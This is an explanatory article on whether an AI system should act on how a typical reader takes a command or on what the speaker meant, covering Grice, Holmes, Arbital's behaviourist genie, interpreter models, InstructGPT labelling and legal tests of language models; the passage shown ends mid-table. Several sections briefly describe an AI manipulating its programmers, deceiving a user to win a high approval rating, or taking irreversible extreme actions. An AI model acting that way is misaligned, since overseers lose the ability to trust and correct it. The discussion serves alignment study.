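# Interpreting commands as a typical human reader would instead of as the speaker meant

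## What is the difference between what a command says, how a typical reader takes it, and what the speaker meant?

Command interpretation is the step between receiving an instruction in ordinary language and acting on it. The words of an instruction usually fit more than one action, so the recipient has to choose one. People seldom notice themselves doing this, but an AI system needs a procedure for it. There are two broad strategies. The system can try to work out what the particular speaker meant, or it can act on a prediction of how most people would take the words in that situation, whoever is speaking. Judges faced a similar choice with contracts and wills long before computers existed, and philosophers of language have developed much of the vocabulary for describing it. In AI safety, the second strategy appeals to people who want a machine to obey its users without learning what each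 one is like.

### One command, three readings

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that can edit her files, "Delete the old drafts in this folder." The folder holds four unfinished documents. She could reasonably want it to delete (A) every version but the latest, (B) drafts from before this year, or (C) everything marked as a draft.

| File | Written | Marked "draft" | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
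|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal, version 1 | last year | no | delete | delete | keep |
| Proposal, version 2 | this year | no | delete | keep | keep |
| Proposal, version 3 | this week | yes | keep | keep | delete |
| Letter, only copy | last year | yes | keep | delete | delete |

Each reading removes a different pair of files, and only A spares the letter.

The *conventional meaning* of the command is what its words mean in English, regardless of who says them or why. It rules out many actions, such as moving the files to another folder or deleting the user's photographs. But it is compatible with A, B and C. "Old" can mean superseded, which gives A, or of a certain age, which gives B. C stretches the word most because it treats "old drafts" as a single label for clutter, though people do talk that way.

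The *speaker's meaning* is what this user intended. Suppose she has already sent the finished proposal from another computer. She wants to delete everything marked "draft" and keep the two unmarked versions as a record of how the text developed. Then she meant C, and an assistant that acts on A would delete the two versions she wanted to keep and leave the two drafts.

The *typical reading* of a command is the interpretation that most members of a stated group of readers would give it in a stated context. If a hundred office workers look at the folder and the command, and seventy of them pick A, then A is the typical reading for office workers. A hundred archivists, who routinely sort things by year, might pick B. A claim about the typical reading must therefore specify the group whose readings count (the *reference population*). Sometimes there is no typical reading. If the office workers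 split 40, 35 and 25, no interpretation has a majority, and a system that outputs the most popular one will hide the disagreement.

### Grice on words and speakers

The modern form of the distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them comes from Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) criticized the theory that a sign's meaning is its tendency, acquired through long conditioning, to produce some attitude in an audience and to result from that attitude in a speaker. He argued that such a theory explains at most a sign's standard meaning, and not what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which can be different. He also pointed out that "Jones is an athlete" tends to make people believe that Jones is tall, though that is not part of what the sentence means.

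Both complaints apply to the typical reading, because it is a fact about how an audience tends to respond. It can include things the words don't mean, and it can miss what the speaker meant.

Grice proposed that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. He applied this to commands too. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. Only the wave means anything in Grice's sense, because it works by getting the driver to understand what the policeman wants. Typing "Delete the old drafts" is like waving. The user intends certain files to disappear because the assistant recognises what she wants. If the right files disappear for some other reason, her intention has not been completely fulfilled on Grice's account, although she may never find out and may not care.

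The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) corrects the common belief that Grice wanted to explain the meaning of words wholly by speakers' intentions. He tentatively suggested this in 1957, but his 1968 account relies on semantic notions that patterns of intention alone cannot supply. Interpreting commands doesn't require settling how far intentions explain word meaning, only recognizing that a command's words can mean something other than what the speaker meant.

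Neale's *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language* credits Grice with a finer division between what a sentence means, what a speaker said by uttering it on a particular occasion, and what the speaker meant. For instance, what the user said concerns one actual folder, which the words "this folder" alone do not identify. None of these three is a fact about readers, so the typical reading has to be added as a fourth. The most similar concept in linguistics is default meaning, such as taking "some of the guests fell ill" to imply that not all of them did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, theorists classify default meanings in several incompatible ways, and their status is "still far from clear". Anyone can measure the typical reading without settling that dispute, by showing people a command in context and counting their answers.

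Grice wrote that when a speaker has not stated her intention, we presume she intends to convey what people normally convey with those words. We need a good reason to accept that she departed from normal usage, such as that she never knew it. Context helps when there is still doubt; for example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. On this view, the typical reading is evidence of what the speaker meant, but better evidence can outweigh it.

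Grice added that explicit plans are comparatively rare. He thought that in a few very difficult cases, a speaker who later explains what he meant is deciding more than remembering. The same may happen with ordinary commands. Our user may not have thought about the letter at all when she typed, in which case there may be no fact about whether she meant it to go.

### Holmes's normal speaker

Almost sixty years before Grice, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, gave normal usage a much larger role. *The Theory of Legal Interpretation* (Holmes, 1899) explains how courts read contracts, statutes and wills, and makes normal usage the standard for interpreting them. The four-page paper is an early and very clear statement of the typical-reader standard, though Holmes offered it as the theory behind views that the English judge Lord Wensleydale and others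 already held.

According to Holmes, a court starts with a word's several dictionary meanings and narrows them by reading the sentence and then the rest of the document. So far it has consulted only the general usages of speech. Often some "play in the joints" remains when the words have to be matched to actual things, and the court then hears evidence about the circumstances. It uses that evidence to ask "what those words would mean in the mouth of a normal speaker of English" who used them in those circumstances. Holmes said that the court does not ask what this particular writer meant.

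Holmes called the normal speaker a variety of the "prudent man", the imaginary careful person courts use to judge conduct. Like the typical reading, this standard is external to the writer, but two differences matter for a machine. A judge imagines the normal speaker, whereas a typical reading comes from counting how real people take the words. Holmes also asked what a normal speaker would mean by the words, not what a reader would understand by them, though he didn't keep the two separate when he justified the rule.

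Holmes reasoned that a contract expresses the wishes of two adversaries. If they meant different things, the law can hold both to the normal sense of the words, or it can let the contract lapse because they never actually agreed. Letting it lapse would make contracts much harder to enforce against whoever stands to lose. Holmes argued that it would also be unjust, because each party has notice that the other will understand the words as a normal speaker would use them, and so cannot complain when a court does the same. He would not even let the parties prove an oral agreement that "five hundred feet" in their contract should mean one hundred inches. He allowed for local and class usage where a normal person in the writer's situation would follow it, which amounts to picking a smaller reference population. He also allowed narrow exceptions, such as ambiguous proper names.

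Less of this carries over to an AI assistant than one might hope. The user and her assistant are not adversaries, and no second party has relied on reading A. The argument from notice works only if she knows that the assistant will take her words as an ordinary reader would. Holmes granted that if a despot held supreme power and would cut off your hand for a mistake, you would probably use every available means to find out what he wanted. An assistant that serves one person, who bears the consequences of its mistakes, is in some ways closer to the despot's subject than to a court. Holmes did refuse to treat statutes differently from contracts, but his reasons for American statutes were partly constitutional. For wills, he relied on the legal requirement that a testator put his wishes in writing, and no such rule covers a typed request to tidy a folder.

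The word "circumstances" is also somewhat vague. If all we know is that the folder has four files, a normal speaker could be almost anyone, but if we add that she has just sent off the finished proposal, likes to keep unmarked versions and wants her drafts gone, she is effectively our user. The more the stated context includes about a particular speaker, the closer the typical reading comes to what she meant, and the less it differs from the result of modelling her. Anyone who adopts the standard for a machine has to decide how much context to include.

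### Why an AI designer would want the standard

The designers' reason differs from the courts'. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a kind of AI that follows orders while knowing little about minds. It is described in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The name plays on the school of psychology that studied behaviour and left inner states alone. A genie is an advanced AI that pursues limited tasks set by a user, and a behaviourist genie is one whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models permits.

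Many of the expected difficulties with advanced AI, such as the system manipulating its programmers, seem to depend on it having a sophisticated model of human minds or of other AIs. A system that understood matter and technology extremely well but barely understood people could still accomplish some very important things. Arbital therefore lists limiting such models as one of the few candidate restrictions that would make an AI safer to build without making it useless.

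There are two kinds of design. In one, the AI has a clean internal structure and may modify itself. It detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds, and handles that problem with a special set of allowed models. This is demanding because the designers need a class of human models that are safe, meaning that none is detailed enough to be a sentient being itself. They also need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans have partly shaped, such as a folder of somebody's documents.

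The other design uses a known algorithm that does not improve itself, and its builders shape its abilities so that it never becomes very good at modelling people. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the system may think about it. The weak point is the monitors' vigilance. Arbital gives the example of a system that tries to open a new human-modelling domain every second, and somebody has to check each attempt by hand.

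The design might include an exception for the programmers. The AI might have a richer model of some of their intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. This exception implies that the AI may need to understand the people who give it orders more fully than the blanket rule permits.

A commenter on the entry writes that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter adds that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, this is a sign of a deep defect that will probably cause trouble some other way. This second objection would be decisive if the restriction were the only safeguard, but Arbital presents it as an addition to others, since a behaviourist genie would still require most of the work on making an AI accept correction. The objection about usefulness is harder to answer. It makes how the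 genie interprets commands important, because a genie that cannot follow ordinary instructions has lost nearly all its usefulness.

Arbital acknowledges that the restriction would block obvious ways of finding out what people value, even for single commands. The typical reading is a natural candidate for a remedy, though Arbital does not propose it. In the clean design, a predictor of typical readings could be one of the allowed human models, since it covers people in general and only one narrow thing they do. In the known-algorithm design, builders could train an *interpreter model* on a fixed collection of human interpretations, with no records of individual users. The assistant would then delete versions 1 and 2 because that is how people take such commands, without modeling what this user believes or wants.

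### Between no understanding and a model of the user

"Do what I mean" was a computing joke and a piece of software before it was a problem in AI safety. The *DWIM* entry in FOLDOC, an online computing dictionary, comes from a glossary of hacker slang and traces the phrase to Warren Teitelman, who wrote a program to correct his own typing errors in a dialect of the programming language Lisp. In an example from the *Interlisp-D Reference Manual*, a programmer types PRETTYPRNT, a function that does not exist. The program searches a list of functions that this user often calls, finds PRETTYPRINT, reports the correction and runs the function. That list is a very small *speaker model*, a representation of what one speaker usually means.

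The results for other speakers were mixed, and the program often miscorrected the typing errors of people whose style differed from Teitelman's. In the best-known story, which is folklore and may be exaggerated, a colleague typed "delete \*$" to remove the backup files his editor had left. There were none, so the program interpreted the command as "delete \*" and began to erase every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen. Most people given that command would have concluded that there was nothing to delete, so the typical reading would have saved his files.

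Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* reuses the phrase for an AI's ability to make better plans by means of an explicit model of what its user wants or believes. The entry arranges six levels of this ability and illustrates several of them with an order to cure a patient's cancer. Applied to the folder, they look like this:

1. *No understanding of human intentions.* The AI proposes a plan, and the user has to spot every bad side effect herself. If the plan would destroy the only copy of the letter, nothing in the system marks that as a problem.
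2. *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike.* The AI has general background knowledge of what people care about, such as not losing the only copy of something. Its plans need fewer rounds of correction.
3. *Do What You Know I Understood.* Now there is a model of human beliefs. If the user seems to expect that the letter will survive and the plan would delete it, the AI reports the mismatch.
4. *Do What I Know I Mean.* The AI has a psychological model that predicts how users behave and, from that, what they prefer. It might guess that she is tidying up after sending the proposal, and choose C.
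5. *Do What I Don't Know I Mean.* The AI extrapolates a little and notices that some further fact, say that the finished proposal never arrived, would change her mind. Arbital advises that it should normally warn her and leave the decision with her.
6. *Extrapolated volition.* The AI does what she, or everyone, would have told it to do with much better knowledge and judgement.

The higher levels need a richer model of the user, which is harder to train, more likely to break, and makes it easier for the AI to deceive her. Arbital also warns that people may become complacent and stop checking the AI's plans because it guesses right 99% of the time, even when the task needs something much closer to certainty. The same warning applies to an AI that is good at predicting how a typical reader would take a command.

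An interpreter model belongs above level 1, since it contains information about what people generally want done when they say such things. It belongs below level 3, since it doesn't compare outcomes with the user's expectations, and below level 4, since it has no psychological model of her. Level 2 is the nearest match because it also relies on knowledge about people in general, but that level concerns side effects people would object to, while the typical reading concerns which task they have set. A system could correctly predict that most readers choose B while having no idea that the loss of the letter would upset anyone.

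The gap between levels 2 and 4 may also be narrower than the list suggests. Arbital describes a level 4 system that builds its model of human psychology by reading a mass of online writing, and an interpreter model learns from human writing too. The designer hopes it will learn only to link commands and contexts to readings, but asking for only that doesn't prevent it from learning more. If people arrive at reading A by thinking about what the user is probably trying to do, a machine that predicts their readings accurately may end up representing what the user is trying to do as well.

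The other open question is whether the strategy fails people like the user who meant C, and whether a designer can help them without building the speaker model that the typical reading was supposed to make unnecessary. Her assistant did what seventy readers in a hundred would have done, and it deleted the two files she wanted to keep. She is an *atypical speaker*, at least for this command, so a better prediction of the typical reading would not have helped her.

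## How can a machine learn the typical reading from human interpreters?

A designer can poll readers in advance on how they interpret many commands, then train a model to predict how they would interpret a new one, since nobody can poll readers every time a user types a command. The procedure has six steps, and several of the most important choices come before training.

1. *Choose the reference population.* Office workers and archivists take "old drafts" differently, so the designer has to decide whose readings count. In practice this often means whoever the company can hire.
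2. *Collect commands.* They should resemble the ones the system will receive. Commands from real users are preferable, since an invented command has no speaker who wanted anything done.
3. *Decide how much context readers see.* They might see the command alone, or the list of files too, or the user's last hour of work. The model has to get the same context later, or it will be answering a different question from the one the readers answered.
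4. *Gather third-party labels.* A *third-party label* is an interpretation supplied by someone who did not write the command. Readers can pick from a list or write their own descriptions. If they write their own, somebody must decide when two descriptions count as the same reading.
5. *Train a predictor.* The result is the interpreter model.
6. *Turn its output into one reading.* The model produces a probability for each reading, but an assistant has to do something definite with the files.

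### What the model should predict

The target is $q(i \mid u, c)$, the share of the reference population who would give reading $i$ to command $u$ in context $c$. Suppose 100 office workers see "Delete the old drafts in this folder" along with the four files, and 70 choose A (every version but the latest), 20 choose B (drafts from before this year) and 10 choose C (everything marked as a draft), which is what our user meant. Then $q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$.

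The interpreter model outputs its own estimate, $\hat q$. The usual way to train it is with a log-likelihood loss. For each label, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reading this reader chose. Averaged over readers, the penalty is

$$-\sum_i q(i \mid u,c)\,\log \hat q(i \mid u,c) \;=\; H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \hat q).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the readers' answers, which measures how much they disagree. Training doesn't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's estimate is from the readers' shares. It is zero when $\hat q = q$ and positive otherwise, so the model does best by reproducing those shares.

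With natural logarithms, an estimate of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an average penalty of 0.80 on our example. An estimate that gives each reading a probability of one third has an average penalty of 1.10. An estimate of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which puts almost all the probability on A, does even worse, at 1.40, because it gets a large penalty for each of the thirty readers who chose another reading.

If the designer replaces the hundred answers with a single majority-vote label, A, the almost-certain model has a loss of only 0.02, while the model that reports the true split has a loss of 0.36. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty. A command that splits readers 70/20/10 gets the same label as one that everybody reads the same way, so the model can't learn from that command's label that readers disagreed.

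How much it helps to train on full label distributions depends on the data. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares small classifiers trained on full label distributions with the same classifiers trained on majority votes. The abstract reports that using the distributions cut the KL divergence from the human annotators by 32% on average, but the results table gives that figure only for the image dataset. For the two language datasets, one about whether a sentence follows from another and one about politeness, the reductions work out at about 13% and 16%. Accuracy at predicting the majority label did not fall significantly on any of the three datasets.

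Designers don't necessarily need a hundred labels per command. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that training on one label drawn at random from the annotators' answers gives the same expected loss as training on the whole distribution. If a reader picks B, the training step pushes the model towards B, and over many draws the pushes balance when the model's predicted distribution $\hat q$ equals the readers' distribution $q$. A label from one randomly chosen reader is noisy, but unlike a majority vote, it is not biased towards the most common answer.

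However, the draws have to vary. In their experiments on images, redrawing the label on every pass through the data gave a loss of 0.50, while keeping each draw fixed for 50 passes gave 0.67. The experiments didn't test commands, but they suggest that a dataset with one permanent label per command can work only if it has enough similar commands for their labels to average out. Such a dataset also gives the designer no direct way to see when readers disagree about a command. Even five readers per command are rather few for that, because with our 70/20/10 population, all five would choose A about one time in six, and the command would look unambiguous.

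### What to do with a 70/20/10 split

The simplest rule is to act on the most common reading, so the assistant deletes versions 1 and 2 every time. If the people who type this command mean A, B and C in the same proportions as readers interpret it, which is a big assumption, then 70 speakers in 100 get what they meant and the other 30 never do.

The assistant could instead sample a reading, choosing A, B or C with probability 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1. Under the same assumption, it would match the speaker only $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 54\%$ of the time, though speakers who meant C would at least have a one in ten chance of being understood. But a user who typed the same command on two identical folders might get different results, which is undesirable in a tool that deletes files.

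The third option is to pass the whole distribution to whatever part of the system chooses the action. This lets it consider each file separately:

| File | Readings that delete it | Share of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, version 1 | A, B | 90% |
| Proposal, version 2 | A | 70% |
| Letter, only copy | B, C | 30% |
| Proposal, version 3 | C | 10% |

Suppose deleting a file the user wanted is five times as bad as leaving one she wanted gone. Then the assistant should delete a file only if the share of readers who would delete it exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. It therefore deletes only version 1, even though none of the hundred readers interpreted the command that way. If a wrongful deletion is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91%, and the assistant deletes nothing and should ask her instead. Our user wanted to keep version 1, so she loses one file under the first setting and none under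 the second. Both are better than losing two, and neither requires the assistant to learn anything about her. But someone has to specify how bad each mistake is, because the readers' labels don't include that.

### InstructGPT

The best-documented large case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI made them by training GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI as labelers. They wrote example answers for some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in one dataset, and ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts in another. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language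 model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model.

The researchers told labelers to infer, as well as they could, what the person behind each prompt wanted, and to skip any prompt that left the task very unclear. The labelers were therefore trying to find the speaker's meaning, but they supplied their own readings of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's intent could differ from what a labeler inferred from the prompt alone, because the labelers did not write the users' prompts. The labelers also generally could not see where a response would be used. Skipping unclear prompts is another drawback for anyone who wants to learn $q$, because it removes commands on which readers probably disagree most.

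The guidelines for the final evaluations told labelers to favour outputs that answer the question a user meant to ask, even if the user "mis-asked it". They also said that "football" shouldn't mean American football, and that "the president" need not be the American one. This second instruction changes whose reading counts as typical, so a labeler in Ohio has to set aside how people in Ohio would understand "football".

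The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which produced none of the training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures seem to measure agreement about which output was better, not about what the prompt meant. Two people can understand a request identically and disagree about which answer is better written. Also, if the task was to choose the better of two outputs, random choices would agree half the time. The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how often a prompt had a typical reading. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money.

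The reward model preserves disagreement among labelers up to a point. Its loss is also a log-likelihood, in this case of the labeler's choice between two outputs. If 70% of labelers prefer a response that acts on reading A to one that acts on C, the best-fitting scores differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the split can be recovered from that gap. The reinforcement learning step then mostly removes this information, because it maximises the score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the earlier model. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the A response over the C response are the earlier model's odds multiplied by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$, for example, that factor is nearly 5,000. Real training doesn't reach the optimum but moves toward it, so the finished model behaves much more like one that always takes the most popular option than like one that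 samples.

A section titled "Who are we aligning to?" describes whose judgements these were. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers influenced the labels too, since they selected labelers partly for agreement with their own judgements, wrote the instructions, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom were admitted from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and so leaned towards the company's own networks. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences. They suggest that future models could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, and point out that when a text disproportionately affects a minority, the labels of that minority's members might deserve more weight than an average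 gives them. Conditioning an interpreter model on particular groups would mean learning a separate $q$ for each reference population.

### Writing the reading down

InstructGPT's labelers wrote or ranked responses without recording how they read the prompt, so a researcher has to guess their readings from the responses and rankings. Some later datasets include the reading itself. One is AIMS, which Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues built to train classifiers that detect harmful requests (*Paved with True Intents*, 2026).

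Six university students described each user's intent in one sentence, based only on the prompt, then rated how harmful the request was. Under the guidelines, they were not to assume anything about the user's true motivation beyond what the text supported. For a prompt that began with an elaborate story about a sharpshooter named Raven and ended by asking for help with aiming in a video game, the annotator wrote that the intent was to get tips on aiming in the game. The final collection has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

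The researchers chose difficult prompts, which an earlier set of classifiers had given a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful, so agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa for safe versus harmful was 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The descriptions of intent had an average similarity of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means that two sentences point in the same direction in a language model's numerical representation. It is hard to tell how much agreement 0.62 reflects, because "delete files from before this year" and "delete files from this year" would probably score as very similar, yet acting on one when the user meant the other would delete files the user wanted to keep.

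AIMS therefore records individual readings well but $q$ poorly. Only 225 prompts have more than one annotation, so the other 1,050 can't show whether annotators disagree. Annotators could also flag prompts that were too ambiguous to annotate reliably, and Ferrao and colleagues removed 11.4% of the raw annotations, mostly because of that flag. As with InstructGPT, some of the commands least likely to have a typical reading never reached the model.

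The other change since 2022 is that language models now do some of the labelling. Ferrao and colleagues used Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, to judge whether a generated description of intent was faithful to the human one. On a sample of 100, it agreed with a human expert 74% of the time, while a second human agreed with the expert 80% of the time. That is good enough to be useful, but *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that studies have found model annotators only partly reproduce the pattern of human disagreement, with results that differ between models. A designer who uses such labels without checking them is taking a language model's readings as the standard instead of those of office workers.

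### Interpretation, action and approval

Learning how readers interpret a command is easily confused with learning what they would do about it or what they would approve of. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also worked on InstructGPT, discussed the latter two in an essay on Arbital. He used the name *act-based agents* for systems that follow a user's short-term preferences rather than pursuing a distant goal. He described three kinds: an approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer.

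*Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines the imitator slightly differently, as an AI whose output matches "what a reference human would do" as closely as possible. Such an imitator, trained on office workers, would handle the folder as an office worker would, perhaps opening the letter first to check what it was. An interpreter model, by contrast, outputs only "A", and something else has to carry A out.

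The difference between imitating people's actions and imitating their interpretations matters more when the job is hard. Most readers understand the command "make this program run twice as fast" but don't know how to do it. A machine that imitates their actions will fail too, whereas one that imitates their interpretation can hand the task to a more capable system. Christiano concedes that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Copying just the interpretation partly avoids that limit, but it gives up some protection, because a one-letter label doesn't include the caution people show when they act, such as checking the letter.

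An assistant that acts on approval has to predict what the approver would approve of. Our user would have approved of C, so an assistant that predicted her approval correctly would have deleted the right files. But to predict it, the assistant would need to know something about her, so it would again need a model of the speaker. InstructGPT is an intermediate case because it learned which outputs strangers preferred after seeing them. This is closer to learning what a reference population approves of than to predicting how that population interprets commands.

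It also matters whether an agent seeks a person's present approval or her later approval. *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, discusses this distinction, which the researcher Abram Demski drew. (IDA is a family of training methods that Christiano proposed for building such agents.) An agent that maximises a person's eventual rating can succeed by deceiving her into giving a high one. If the agent instead evaluates its plans by her present view, a plan to deceive her scores badly because she objects to it now. But no human can inspect billions of plans, so the agent needs a learned substitute for her, and the substitute can be wrong. An interpreter model is likewise a learned substitute for a panel of readers, although its task is much narrower.

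Christiano thinks that act-based agents can tolerate a fair amount of error, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that the user would not approve of being killed. In the comments, he describes an objection from Yudkowsky that a system that predicts humans might infer that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in the wrong utilities, and do something irreversible. Christiano replies that any human would find this prediction comically bad, and that the question is how hard it is for a machine to notice that it is bad, or at least uncertain.

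Another commenter, Ryan Carey, finds Christiano's view plausible for actions within the range of what humans do. He expects trouble when the system optimises, because a search for the highest-scoring action can lead to an extreme one for which the predictor is wrong. The drafts example is fairly safe because the model only ranks A, B and C. A system that searched every possible description of a task for the one with the highest predicted popularity would be much more prone to this problem. A cautious designer would let the model choose only among candidates proposed by readers or by a generator trained on readers' answers.

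### Separating the interpreter from the planner

If the machine imitates people only in how they interpret commands, the designer can split it into two parts. An interpreter model turns the user's words into a formal description of the task, and a separate planner receives only that description and works out what to do. This design suits someone who wants a behaviourist genie because knowledge about people can stay in the interpreter, while the planner, which may be far more capable, deals only with files or machinery.

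One common notation for the description is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the properties they can have, and the available actions, along with each action's required conditions and effects. For the folder, it might define a "delete" action that requires a file to exist and makes it stop existing. The problem file lists the actual objects, the initial facts, and the goal. Under reading A, the goal would be that versions 1 and 2 no longer exist and that version 3 and the letter still do. The planner then finds the two deletions.

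The half of the goal about what should still exist is easy to leave out. Without it, deleting the entire folder also achieves the goal, and if the domain file has an action for that, it takes one step instead of two. Human readers who chose A assumed the letter would survive. The planner works only from the stated goal, so the interpreter has to write down much of what readers would leave unsaid. The interpreter can't learn how to do that from labels that only record "A".

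*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a working robot system called LIMP, in which a language model translates an instruction into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and in what order. The model uses context to work out, for example, that "the blue one" is a blue sofa. A planner then works from the formula. The translation is the weak point, because if the model picks the wrong object or order, the planner may carry out the wrong task flawlessly.

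Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. A planner will detect that the description omits an object or sets an impossible goal, but not that the user meant C, because deleting versions 1 and 2 is a valid task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which GPT-4o wrote PDDL with correct syntax 96.1% of the time but with the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that current models routinely did well at translating informal goals for testing video games. It attributes some of the remaining failures to the ambiguity of ordinary language, and better command of PDDL won't prevent those failures.

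Part of the difficulty is that a formal language requires decisions that English lets people avoid. "Old", for example, has to become either a date or a relation between versions. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, compare this to translating a sentence about a nurse into a language with grammatical gender, where the translator has to choose a gender or add words to say that it is unspecified. The paper distinguishes speakers who leave something out because they expect the listener to infer it from those who don't care. In the second case any choice will do. Reader labels don't separate the two, since an even split between A and B could mean that the command was unclear or that either reading would have been fine. It would help to ask readers to mark every reading they consider acceptable, as well as the one they would choose.

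Wagner and colleagues also apply a result from information theory to the split. If each stage of a process sees only the output of the stage before it, information about the original can be lost but never regained. Let $Y$ be the outcome the user has in mind, $F$ the formal description and $\hat Y$ what the planner produces. Then $I(Y;\hat Y) \le I(Y;F)$, where $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A planner that sees only $F$ cannot recover anything about the user's wishes that the interpreter left out. The designer hid the user from the planner for this reason, but it also means the planner cannot correct the interpreter's misreading of the user.

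It would help to let the interpreter pass on several descriptions with their shares, so that the planner could delete version 1 and leave the doubtful files alone. The planner also needs a way to send questions back to the interpreter. If version 2 turns out to be locked, the planner has no basis for deciding whether the user would rather force the deletion or leave the file in place, so the interpreter has to predict what most readers would say.

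## How accurately do current models predict how people read?

The most direct tests come from American law. US judges often give a disputed word in a statute or contract its "ordinary meaning", roughly how ordinary speakers of American English would understand it. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts suggesting at a Supreme Court hearing that polling a hundred ordinary speakers would probably be the best way to settle such questions. That is almost exactly how one would measure a typical reading. Courts only occasionally look at surveys, though, and in 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on the Eleventh Circuit, suggested that they consult language models.

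Judge Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of a disputed phrase in two concurring opinions, in which a judge who agrees with the outcome adds remarks of his own. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether a contractor who installs an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". In *United States v. Deleon*, it was whether someone threatened with a gun has been "physically restrained". Newsom argued that the models should be able to predict how ordinary people use words because they had trained on everything from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. In *Snell* he called himself "a pretty firm 'maybe'", and in *Deleon* he described the models as an aid to use alongside dictionaries. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) describes reactions that ran from enthusiastic to decidedly sceptical.

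Newsom's argument has a gap. A model that has learned how people use "landscaping" can write a plausible sentence about a garden. Telling a judge whether people would count a trampoline as landscaping is a different skill, because the model has to describe usage instead of continuing it. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that chatbots answer such questions mostly by imitating what people have written about words in places like dictionaries, textbooks and language forums. For an assistant that acts on commands, the source of the answers matters little if they match readers' answers, and testing has to show whether they do.

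"Accurate" could mean that a model picks the most common reading, predicts how readers split, or gives the same answer when the question is reworded. In the earlier example, office workers split 70/20/10 over "Delete the old drafts in this folder", with most choosing A (every version but the latest). Predicting that split is harder than picking A. A model that always answers A with complete certainty finds the most common reading and is perfectly stable, but its answers don't show the assistant that 30% of readers would disagree.

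### The insurance scenarios

Purushothama and colleagues tested models on 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages the GPS navigation system in his car. The question is whether he is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

The human answers came from an earlier study by Brandon Waldon and colleagues, who recruited more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States. Each story received about 30 answers of "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Most people thought the policyholder was covered in 84 of the stories and not covered in the other 54.

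Purushothama and colleagues then gave the stories to 15 models. One was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and the rest were open models ranging from the very small GPT-2 to versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the first word of the reply, did the same for "no", and took the larger total as the model's answer.

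These stories are closer to commands than most legal material, because the reader has to decide how much a phrase covers. But nobody in them asks the reader to do anything, and some people may have answered "yes" out of sympathy with Steve. None of the models had been trained specifically on human interpretations of this kind, so this tests off-the-shelf language models, not the interpreter models a designer could build.

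### Finding the most common reading

GPT-4 did best. Its probabilities predicted the majority's answer for 83% of the stories, or about 115 of 138. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%, because that was the majority's answer for 84 stories.

| Model | R² with human answers | Majority answer predicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 79% |
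| Ministral, 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 0.20 | 67% |
| Always "covered" | – | 61% |

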